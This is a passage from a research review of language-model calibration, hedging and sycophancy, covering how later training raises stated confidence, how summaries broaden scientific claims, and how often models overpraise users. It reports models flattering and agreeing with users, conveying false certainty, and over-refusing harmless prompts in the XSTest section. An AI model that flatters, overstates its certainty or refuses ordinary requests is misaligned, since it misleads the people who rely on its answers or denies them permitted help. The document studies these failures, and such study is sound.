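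When Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the exchange, the ratio hardly changed (0.75 instead of 0.78 for the larger model, and 1.41 instead of 1.42 for the smaller). They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the ratio would have been about the same whatever number the model had stated. If so, the ratio can't explain why that number was too high. The ratio also doesn't show that the people who wrote the confidence texts were overconfident. TracVC does offer tentative evidence that a model can learn how people state confidence without learning when that confidence is justified.

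### Calibration before and after later training

Most studies of calibration report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. Underconfidence raises the ECE just as overconfidence does. A model can also have a low ECE and still answer many questions wrong. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model only to reduce this error, which fell almost to zero, but accuracy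 fell to 25%.

The main evidence against inheriting overconfidence from human writing is that base models are well calibrated, even though they have learned from little besides human text. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration even in base models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it isn't just a by-product of general ability. The loss of calibration in later training is an old finding. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment in which a model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated but lost much of that calibration after reinforcement learning.

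In the 2022 experiment, a single temperature setting of 2.5 also largely fixed the model's calibration on several tasks. Temperature flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities by dividing their logarithms by a number $T$ and rescaling. At $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 95% and 5% for two options become about 76% and 24%. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the differences between the model's probabilities but kept them in a useful order.

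*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later extended the finding beyond multiple choice. It had models write short free-form answers to trivia questions and used the average token probability as the confidence. In all three families tested (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo2), the base version was better calibrated than the assistant version. The OLMo2 developers publish checkpoints from each stage, and all of them, including the one after SFT, were worse calibrated than the base model. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, by contrast, SFT did little harm and DPO did a lot.

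Tan and colleagues also used the base model to correct the assistant's confidence. The assistant wrote an answer, and they took the base model's probabilities for that answer as the confidence. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, this lowered the ECE from 17 to 3 points for Llama, from 34 to 11 for Qwen and from 21 to 3 for OLMo2. It worked less well elsewhere. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, Llama's ECE fell only from 45 to 25 points. So a base model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated too, at least when another model wrote the answer.

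People normally test base models with plain text and assistants with a chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's), so the template could account for some of the difference in calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effects of the template and later training in six pairs of models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 6 points for the base models, 19 for the assistants without the template, and 22 with it. Most of the increase therefore came from later training, and the template added a little. The total rise was 5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model but 36 for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

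These results concern models' probabilities, and adjusting those doesn't necessarily change the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, models still used phrases that strengthen a claim more often than phrases that weaken it.

### What models say about their own certainty

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured both kinds of confidence on three pairs of models. They showed each model the answer it had given the highest probability and asked for the probability that it was correct. ARC-Easy contains grade-school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions. Each table cell lists the base model first and the assistant second. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

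| Model and test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
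| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

The ECE of the probabilities rose in all nine cases. In eight of the nine, the base model's average stated confidence was below its accuracy, often far below. After later training, the Llama and Mistral assistants stated confidence that exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 32 points on every test. The Qwen assistant stated more confidence than its base model, but still less than its accuracy warranted.

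If models learned to overstate their confidence from human text, the base versions should overstate it too, and mostly they didn't. This is evidence against inheritance from pretraining text, but it isn't decisive. A base model has seen few exchanges in which someone asks for a probability and gets only a number in reply. The researchers forced it to produce one, so the low average probabilities it gave could mean that it had no settled way of answering.

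The two studies seem to disagree about whether later training harms the calibration of stated confidence. Proskurina and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of nine cases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it rose for all six of their models, whether the model gave a percentage or chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The results probably differ because Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had picked, which was usually right, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong.

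Suppose a base model assigns 50% confidence to every answer and its assistant version assigns 90%. If a test scores only the answers the model picks, and 75% of those are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 25 points to 15. If it scores all four options for each question, of which 25% are right, the gap rises from 25 points to 65. The same increase in confidence can therefore look like an improvement on one test and a failure on the other. Both sets of results are consistent with later training simply raising the model's stated confidence, whether or not it was too low before.

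### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model states more confidence in an answer because the answer appears to be its own. They showed assistants a question with one of the four options given as the answer, either in the assistant's turn of the conversation or in the user's turn. The researchers inserted the answer in both versions, so the model never wrote it.

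Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's, by an average of 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points on the verbal scale. A third measure, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked if the answer is correct, rose by 16 points. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one can be right. Depending on the measure, it added up to 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the assistant's. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed the same effect, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

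Sycophancy would predict the opposite, since a model that defers to users should be more confident in answers the user proposed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose instead that the model treats an answer's presence in its own turn as evidence that the answer is correct, on the assumption that it would otherwise have given a different one. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer itself.

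The effect could still have a human source. People who have just asserted something in writing usually stand by it, so a model could learn from ordinary text that confident statements follow a writer's own claims. To test this, one could give a base model a story in which a character rates either her own answer or a friend's. The experiment with chat turns can't test it, because base models haven't learned what the turns mean. Wording may also account for some of the gap, because in the percentage version the researchers asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

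### Explanations that need no overconfident writers

Later training could make models overconfident even if everyone who contributed to it was perfectly calibrated. One way is through scoring. Take a question on which a model's evidence supports answer A with 60% probability and answer B with 40%. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A exactly 60%. Now suppose training gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected score is

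$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model should always answer A, and it will then be right 60% of the time while giving its answer a probability of 100%. The reward has produced 40 points of overconfidence, although no person involved was overconfident. The same reasoning applies to preference training that pushes a model towards the best-rated response, where raters' dislike of uncertainty may add to the effect.

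The same incentive discourages a model from answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine give no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric, that answer may still score lower than a passable one that contains made-up facts.

This shows that the incentive exists and is widespread, but not how much of the overconfidence in actual models comes from it. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers ($t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions). One could test the incentive's effect by training otherwise identical models with and without such penalties, but the paper reports no such experiment.

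The other explanation is that overconfidence comes from the demonstrations used in SFT. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can teach a model to make things up when the example answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. Suppose annotators write 100 answers, looking up whatever they need, and all 100 are correct and direct. The model has learned only 60 of the facts. Next-token loss rewards a direct answer every time, so the model learns to answer directly whether or not it has learned the fact. If it has also learned the answers to 60% of new questions, about 40% of its replies will be confident guesses.

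Having annotators write "I don't know" when they are stuck doesn't help much, because the model then learns to decline questions that are hard for people, including some it could have answered. To write suitable examples, the annotators would have to know which questions the model can answer. In a sense, the model inherits its overconfidence from the annotators. Their confidence was justified by the facts they had looked up, and the model copies their manner without having those facts.

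Fine-tuning experiments give this argument some support. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its rate of hallucination (confident false statements) at first and raise it later. One would expect this order if the model first learned from the examples that agree with what it already knew and only later memorized the others. But the rate of false statements does not directly measure confidence.

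Neither explanation covers all the evidence. SFT did little of the damage in the Mistral lineage, which counts against demonstrations as the main cause, but it did some in OLMo2, so scoring or ratings can't be the only cause. How much each matters in a given model may depend on who or what wrote the demonstrations and how hard the developers optimized for scores.

Adjusting the temperature can help show where overconfidence comes from. If rewards sharpen all the probabilities in the same way, one temperature setting should correct the overconfidence. If demonstrations teach a model to assert facts it lacks, the excess confidence should be concentrated on the questions it can't answer, and a single setting should help less. In the 2022 experiment, adjusting the temperature removed most of the error. Tan and colleagues fitted the temperature to answers marked as right or wrong, which lowered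 the ECE on TriviaQA from 17 points to 2 for Llama, but on MMLU only from 26 to 23 for Qwen. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, temperature reduced the error of a model trained with DPO from 20 points to 11, while further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it to 2. Uniform sharpening thus seems to be a large part of the problem in some models and a small part in others.

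### Easy and hard questions

A model could also have learned its stated confidence from how people judge themselves. Xiong and colleagues (2024), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, suggest that models state too much confidence because they imitate how people express certainty. If so, a model might also reproduce the pattern in Moore and Healy's quiz takers, whose estimates of their own scores changed with the difficulty of the quiz, but by less than their actual scores did.

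*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, and found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. The figures from Proskurina and colleagues are consistent with this. The Llama assistant was right 82%, 76% and 68% of the time on the three tests, but its average stated confidence was 90%, 91% and 92%. The quiz takers' estimates moved by almost 0.9 points for every point of difference in their actual scores. The comparison is loose because the quizzes differed much more in difficulty than these tests do, and people judged a whole quiz rather than one answer.

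A stated confidence that stays near 90% whatever the question might come from how often certain numbers appear in human text, though it doesn't look like human self-assessment. Zhou and colleagues found that some percentages are far more common than others in the Pile, with peaks at 50%, 95% and 100%, which they attribute partly to phrases such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval". A model with no good way of judging its own answer could give a high number because high numbers are common. No one has tested this directly, and the low figures from most of the base models above count against it.

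Xu and colleagues found that the models behaved more like people when asked for their confidence first and their answer afterwards, in separate prompts. This reduced overconfidence and made their stated confidence follow difficulty more closely. The result fits the experiment that varied whose answer the model was rating, since a model that hasn't answered yet has no answer of its own to rate highly. It also suggests that the models had some information about difficulty that their usual stated confidence didn't reflect.

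The best evidence of inheritance in this study comes from personas. When Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age, stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while accuracy stayed the same. Scoring for correct answers can't easily explain this, because it doesn't favor sounding surer in one role than in another when the answers are equally good. The stereotypes more likely came from people, but all three models had been trained further after pretraining, so they could have learned them from pretraining text, demonstrations or ratings.

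## Hedging: too little, too much and in the wrong places

A model's hedging can go wrong in three ways. It can state a guess as fact, leaving out a hedge the reader needs. It can add a caveat to a claim there is no reason to doubt, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Or it can hedge about as often as people do, but hedge answers it is no less sure of than the rest. Counting hedges can reveal missing and surplus ones if the count can be compared with human writing about the same things in the same situation. Finding misplaced hedges also requires measuring how unsure the model is, because they don't change the count.

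### Missing hedges

The most direct comparison of people and models is a persuasion experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up). On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Relative to the amount they wrote, human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models.

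This gap probably reflects people's courtesy, habit or attempts to sound natural, and has little to do with doubt. Except on questions about future events, the researchers told the persuaders the correct answer, so a person who wrote "maybe" often knew it. The models had instructions to persuade, so the result doesn't show how they hedge when someone simply asks them a question.

The 40% figure also depends on counting hedges per word. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14, so at those lengths a conversation with Claude would contain roughly three and a half times as many hedges as one with a person, even though hedges made up a smaller share of Claude's words. The word list is crude, too, because it omits "I think" but includes "about", so Claude's remark that Darwin "wrote about beagles" counts as hedged.

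The models left out hedges, but how densely Claude and the human persuaders hedged did not predict whether quiz takers followed their advice. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did predict it, and the models used more of them. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time.

Models also rarely hedge outside persuasion. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o ten worked examples before each multiple-choice question, all containing an epistemic marker such as "I think it might be A". In English, GPT-4o produced a marker only 29% of the time. Ulmer and colleagues (2025), cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), found that models hedge little because they prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness. That would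 suggest later training is the cause, since people answering questions on Stack Exchange hedge fairly often.

Summaries are a useful test because the original text already contains the qualifications, and the model only has to keep them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. A summary can broaden a claim without dropping a hedge word, for example by changing "the drug reduced pain in this trial" to "the drug reduces pain", so counting hedges would miss the change.

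Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human writers, and found that the odds of a summary containing a broad generalization were 4.85 times higher for models. Odds ratios overstate differences in frequency when the event is common. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralized, for example, about 55% of model summaries would, which is less than three times as many. Even so, models seem to amplify a human habit. How much they amplify it depends on which people they are compared with, because a third of the press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied also made stronger causal claims than the papers behind them. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem doesn't seem to go away as models become more capable.

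A later check gave milder results. *SciZoom*, a collection of machine-learning papers and summaries, used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to list the main contributions of papers that had no usable list. Two annotators compared 223 of these items with the papers and judged 92% fully supported, 8% partly supported and none unsupported. Still, about a third of the 50 papers had at least one item that was only partly supported. Authors also hedge little when they list contributions, so the model had fewer hedges to drop. Medical findings are a harder test because their samples are limited and the causes are uncertain.

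### Surplus caveats

People often complain that chatbots add needless disclaimers, but measurements are harder to find. Needless disclaimers are difficult to count partly because the same one, such as a reminder to see a doctor, can be useless to one reader and important to another.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) offers some evidence that language models avoid committing to a position more often than human writers do. It compares 75 essays by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four language models, on similar topics. All the human essays date from before November 2022. The models were instructed to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Even so, 24% of their essays left the question open at the end, compared with 8% of the non-experts' essays and 3% of the experts'.

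This comparison is hard to interpret because the models were told to engage with uncertainty and may have added open endings to comply, whereas the human writers had no such instruction. Many of the experts' essays also came from magazines such as *The New Yorker* and *Aeon*, whose editors may well cut a non-committal last paragraph. The human baseline is therefore published prose, which is probably more decisive than unedited writing.

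Outright refusals are the extreme case of not committing, and they are easier to count than hedges. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a set of prompts that includes 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2's chat version refused more than a third of these questions with Meta's default safety instructions and about one in seven without them. The model and its pretraining were the same in both cases, so the instructions must account for the difference.

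The remaining refusals could come from safety training or from pretraining text. Safety training seems more likely, because web forums are full of people explaining how to kill a process, and few forum users would refuse because of the word "kill".

The origin of disclaimers is less clear, because human writing contains many of them. Medical websites tell readers to consult a doctor, and investment newsletters say they are not giving financial advice. Jackson and colleagues (2025), cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that models were less likely to explain a probability in words when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. This could come from developers' caution about sensitive topics or from imitation of human professionals, who also choose their words carefully with frightened patients.

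Pretraining may supply the wording of a disclaimer, and later training may determine how often it appears. One could test this by giving a base model and its assistant version the same harmless medical questions, each in both calm and anxious wording. If only the assistant added disclaimers to the anxious versions, later training would be the likelier source. Bakhshi and Röttger tested only finished assistants, so their results can't separate the effects of the two stages.

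### Misplaced hedges

A hedge is faithful if it reflects how unsure the model is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure this by asking a model the same question many times. For each claim in an answer, they estimate how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and what share of the repeated answers agree with the claim. For $n$ claims, faithfulness is

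$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert d_i - c_i \rvert$$

where $d_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$ and $c_i$ is the share of agreeing answers. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "definitely" opened in 1912, with a decisiveness of 1, but gives 1912 in only four of ten further attempts. The gap is 0.6, so faithfulness is 0.4. If it had written "perhaps 1912", with a decisiveness of 0.4, the hedge would have been perfectly faithful, even if the bridge opened in 1920.

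Unlike calibration, faithfulness doesn't depend on accuracy. But the average faithfulness score can be misleading, because a model that never hedges will score well on questions to which it always gives the same answer. Questions where its answers vary therefore have to be examined separately. Yona and colleagues concluded that models convey their uncertainty poorly, although fine-tuning can help.

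This test assumes that words have the strength people give them. A model could instead use "fairly certain" in its own way, and readers could learn what it means if the model were consistent. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models for this consistency on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to law. They recorded how often answers with each such phrase were right, and used that rate as the confidence for later answers with the same phrase.

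Within one set of questions, this worked fairly well, with an average calibration error of 8 points. When they applied the rates to a different set, the error rose to 18 points, slightly more than the 17 points from asking the models for a number. The order of the markers barely carried over either. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking on every set of questions and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation was 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. So even if "probably" were more reliable than "likely" on medical questions, it might not be on arithmetic.

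The accuracy of answers containing a marker such as "fairly certain" mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set (an average correlation of 0.76). The marker therefore reflected how hard the subject was more than how sure the model was of the particular answer. More accurate models were more consistent.

Liu, Zong and colleagues also note that only 4 of 49 combinations of model and question set had a marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. They take this as a failure to express uncertainty, but that is a strange standard because even a pure guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

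People aren't perfectly consistent either. A meteorologist who calls rain "likely" and a surgeon who calls a complication "likely" may have very different probabilities in mind. Models could have learned some of their inconsistency from this kind of variation, but this experiment can't show that because it didn't include human answers to the same questions.

The figures from Rathi and colleagues suggest that the problem is worse in some models than in others. In English, GPT-4o was wrong on 19% of all questions but on only 11% of those it answered with a strong marker such as "It is definitely", so its strong markers were of some use in judging whether an answer was right. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 33% of all questions and on 36% of those it answered with a strong marker, so its strong markers gave readers no reason to trust an answer more.

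A model may misplace hedges because it lacks a good estimate of its own uncertainty or because it can't put that estimate into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues isolated the second problem by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and asked them to choose from seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when the input was repeated, but across different inputs, the order of the phrases often didn't match the order of the probabilities. Replacing the raw estimates with a ready-made summary didn't fix this, which suggests that the models have trouble choosing the words.

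The models did even worse when they had to describe how certain the overall estimate was. The scoring may partly explain this, because it penalized models that left some of the seven phrases unused. All the simulated estimates were fairly precise, so a model that answered reasonably might never have called one "completely uncertain" and would have lost points for that.

Some hedges may not refer to any particular doubt at all. Bakhshi separates markers that limit a claim or point to evidence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from what he calls performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without doing either. An essay that calls a question deeply complex but never explains which part is unclear would be an example. He reports the following rates per sentence:

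| Writers | Markers that limit a claim | Performed hesitancy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 |
| Language models | 0.242 | 0.114 |

Overall, the models hedged about as often as the experts (0.36 markers per sentence versus 0.34). But performed hesitancy made up about a third of the models' hedging and only a sixth of the experts'. One would expect this if the models had learned the style of careful writing but not when caution is needed.

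The evidence for that reading is thin. A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against human judgement. He thinks the instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have encouraged it. He measured only the wording, so calling the hesitancy "performed" is an interpretation. Nobody knows whether the models were more unsure of the claims they hedged in this way.

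### One model in five languages

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers tend to use weak expressions such as "maybe" routinely, while German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often. If models copy human hedging, a single model should hedge differently in each language when asked the same questions.

Rathi and colleagues used 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Human raters then sorted GPT-4o's markers into weak, moderate and strong. The last two columns give percentages of the answers that contained a marker.

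| Language | Accuracy | Answers with a marker | Result among marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77% | 77% | 59% weak |
| French | 76% | 89% | 9% weak |
| English | 81% | 29% | 4% weak, 42% strong |
| German | 78% | 55% | 53% strong |
| Mandarin | 76% | 23% | 80% strong |

The differences follow the human norms, and a difference in knowledge can't explain them. GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese and Mandarin, but most of its markers were weak in Japanese and strong in Mandarin. A training reward that favors confident answers everywhere also can't explain why the model hedges so much in Japanese. The most likely source is something specific to each language, and human writing in that language is the obvious candidate.

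The prompts may also explain part of the difference between languages, but not all of it. Speakers of each language supplied the markers in the ten worked examples, so GPT-4o didn't have to rely on local customs learned in training. But in every language, five of the examples expressed certainty and five expressed uncertainty. If the model had simply copied them, around half of its markers would have been weak in every language. Instead, 4% were weak in English and 59% in Japanese.

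The raters' standards also differed between languages. Four of the five most common weak markers in Japanese end in *to omou*, which means "I think". French and German raters classed the plain equivalents of "I think it is" as moderate, and "It is likely" was classed as weak in German but moderate in English. Part of the gap may therefore come from how speakers of different languages interpret equivalent phrases. This weakens the comparison of strength, but it doesn't count much against inheritance, because a model that habitually ends Japanese answers with *to omou* has still picked up a Japanese convention.

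The percentages also leave out answers without a marker, which made up 71% of the English answers and 23% of the Japanese ones. Including them makes the contrast larger. About 45% of all Japanese answers contained a weak marker, compared with about 1% of all English answers.

Readers seem to allow for the convention. In one test, bilingual speakers saw the start of an answer, worded to express some degree of confidence or doubt, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the answers more in Japanese than in English at every level of confidence, so a Japanese hedge apparently signals less doubt than its English translation. GPT-4o's frequent hedging in other answers still didn't make its confident Japanese answers safe to trust, since 15% of those with strongly confident wording were wrong.

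The experiment can't show at which stage the model learned these habits. GPT-4o is a finished assistant, and OpenAI may have trained it on demonstrations and ratings from speakers of each language. To trace the habits to pretraining, researchers would have to test a multilingual base model and count hedges in the Japanese and English parts of its training text.

### Influence in the other direction

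People now write with the help of language models, so the models' habits may be spreading into human text. One possible sign comes from *SciZoom*, a collection of 44,946 machine-learning papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Hedging in the abstracts fell by 22.8% after ChatGPT's release, from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

Hedging fell by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods, so a change in which conferences the collection covers doesn't explain the drop. Stock phrases spread at the same time. The share of abstracts containing "existing methods often" rose about tenfold.

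The evidence is correlational. The researchers compared papers from before and after a single date without knowing which authors used a model. They also didn't adjust for changes in topic or paper length, and full papers were almost 50% longer in the later period. A field's papers would hedge less as it moved from tentative theories to measured performance, even if no one used ChatGPT.

There is also a problem of scale. Liang and colleagues (2025), cited in *SciZoom*, estimated that by September 2024, models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer-science abstracts. Suppose that the other 77.5% kept the old rate of 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words. Even if the modified abstracts contained no hedges at all, the average would be

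$$0.775 \times 1.88 + 0.225 \times 0 \approx 1.46$$

which is almost exactly the observed rate of 1.45. At that level of use, models would have had to delete every hedge they came across to account for the whole decline. Machine-learning researchers may use models more than other computer scientists do, and light editing could remove hedges without showing up in the estimate. Otherwise, some of the decline must come from the authors themselves.

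A direct test would compare authors' drafts with the versions a model returned when asked to improve the writing. If the model consistently removed words such as "may" and "suggest", models would be at least one cause of the decline, and later models trained on these papers would learn from text with fewer hedges.

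## False encouragement: praise, validation and agreement

False encouragement concerns how a model responds to the user's work, feelings and opinions, whereas hedges and boosters affect how it presents its own claims. Suppose a user writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and that she feels stupid for taking so long to work it out. An assistant could praise her work ("You set this up carefully"), validate her feelings ("It's normal to find this frustrating") or agree with her claim ("Yes, it's 54").

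A model can praise, validate or agree with a user without doing the other two. Suppose a user answers 54 when the correct answer is 56. "You set this up carefully, but the answer is 56" only praises the user, "Yes, it's 54" only agrees, and "It's normal to find this frustrating, but the answer is 56" only validates the user's feelings. A model can also validate conduct, for example by telling a man who insulted his daughter that he did nothing wrong.

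*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of praise without agreement or validation. A user presented the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as profound, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". The sentence makes no clear claim to agree with, and the user had expressed no feelings to validate.

Most research has been about agreement. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 44 studied open agreement with a user's factual errors, while only 12 studied open praise and 11 studied open validation of feelings. They also surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem. The experts reliably counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about softened criticism and a comforting tone.

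A model's score on one of these behaviours is a poor predictor of its score on another. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of eight models when it gave personal advice, but Fanous and colleagues (2025) had ranked it the most sycophantic when users disputed its factual answers. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreement and praise correspond to separate patterns in a model's internal activity, so researchers can strengthen or weaken one without changing the other. Two models with the same overall sycophancy score may therefore need different remedies, as *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues.

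### Measuring excess praise

Counting compliments is not enough to measure false encouragement, because some compliments are deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore built a measure called SyPr, which subtracts the praise a contribution warrants from the praise the model gave. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads the reply sentence by sentence and picks out praise for the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It rates the strength of each instance, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The sum for each type is the observed praise, $P$.
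2. A formula estimates the warranted praise, $W$, from the quality of the contribution, $V$, and the ability one would expect of this user, $E$. Both run from 0 to 1.
3. The excess for each type is $P - W$, or zero if the model gave less praise than the contribution warranted. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses.

To set the constants in the formula, two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as containing excessive praise or not, and the team fitted the formula to part of those labels. With the constants rounded, it is

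$$W = 3.22 \times \sigma\bigl(-1.34 + 4.23\,(V - E)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps warranted praise between 0 and 3.22, however well or badly the user does.

Suppose a reply to a school arithmetic problem praises the answer twice, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, so $P = 1.4$. Suppose also that we expect a five-year-old to get 10% of such problems right and an engineer 95%. A correct answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0.

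| User and answer | $V - E$ | Warranted praise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, right | 0.90 | 2.97 | 0 |
| Engineer, right | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Child, wrong | −0.10 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Engineer, wrong | −0.95 | 0.02 | 1.38 |

The same reply is excessive for everyone except the child who got the answer right. The weights for the three types of praise range from 0.15 to 0.33, so the reply to the engineer's right answer would get a final score between 0.09 and 0.20. The fitting procedure pushed the scores of excessive replies above 0.05, so this reply would count as excessive with any of the weights.

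Each type of praise has its own allowance, so a reply that flatters in several ways can score lower than one that gives the same total amount of praise in a single way. If the model had given the engineer 0.7 of praise for his answer and 0.7 for his reasoning, neither amount would exceed 0.79 and the excess would be zero.

Vennemeyer and colleagues checked SyPr against labels they had not used for fitting. Given a random pair of one excessive and one acceptable reply, SyPr scores the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 70% when asked to judge the replies directly. A separate label for emotional validation did no better than chance (48%), so how much a reply validates the user is almost no help in predicting whether it overpraises her.

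Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, then labelled replies using only a definition of praise. The authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 between the two authors and 0.58 between the two teachers, but averaged only 0.45 between a teacher and the authors' labels. This suggests that outsiders can recognize excess praise but differ somewhat from the authors on which replies contain it. SyPr's success rate against the teachers' labels was 84%.

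### How often models overpraise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested four models on 13,200 combinations of user and contribution. In half of them, the user added "What do you think?" after the contribution. The figures are percentages of replies.

| Model | Any praise | Excess praise | Excess without the question | Excess with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
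| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8 | 29.0 | 20.4 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2 | 32.3 | 29.1 | 35.6 |

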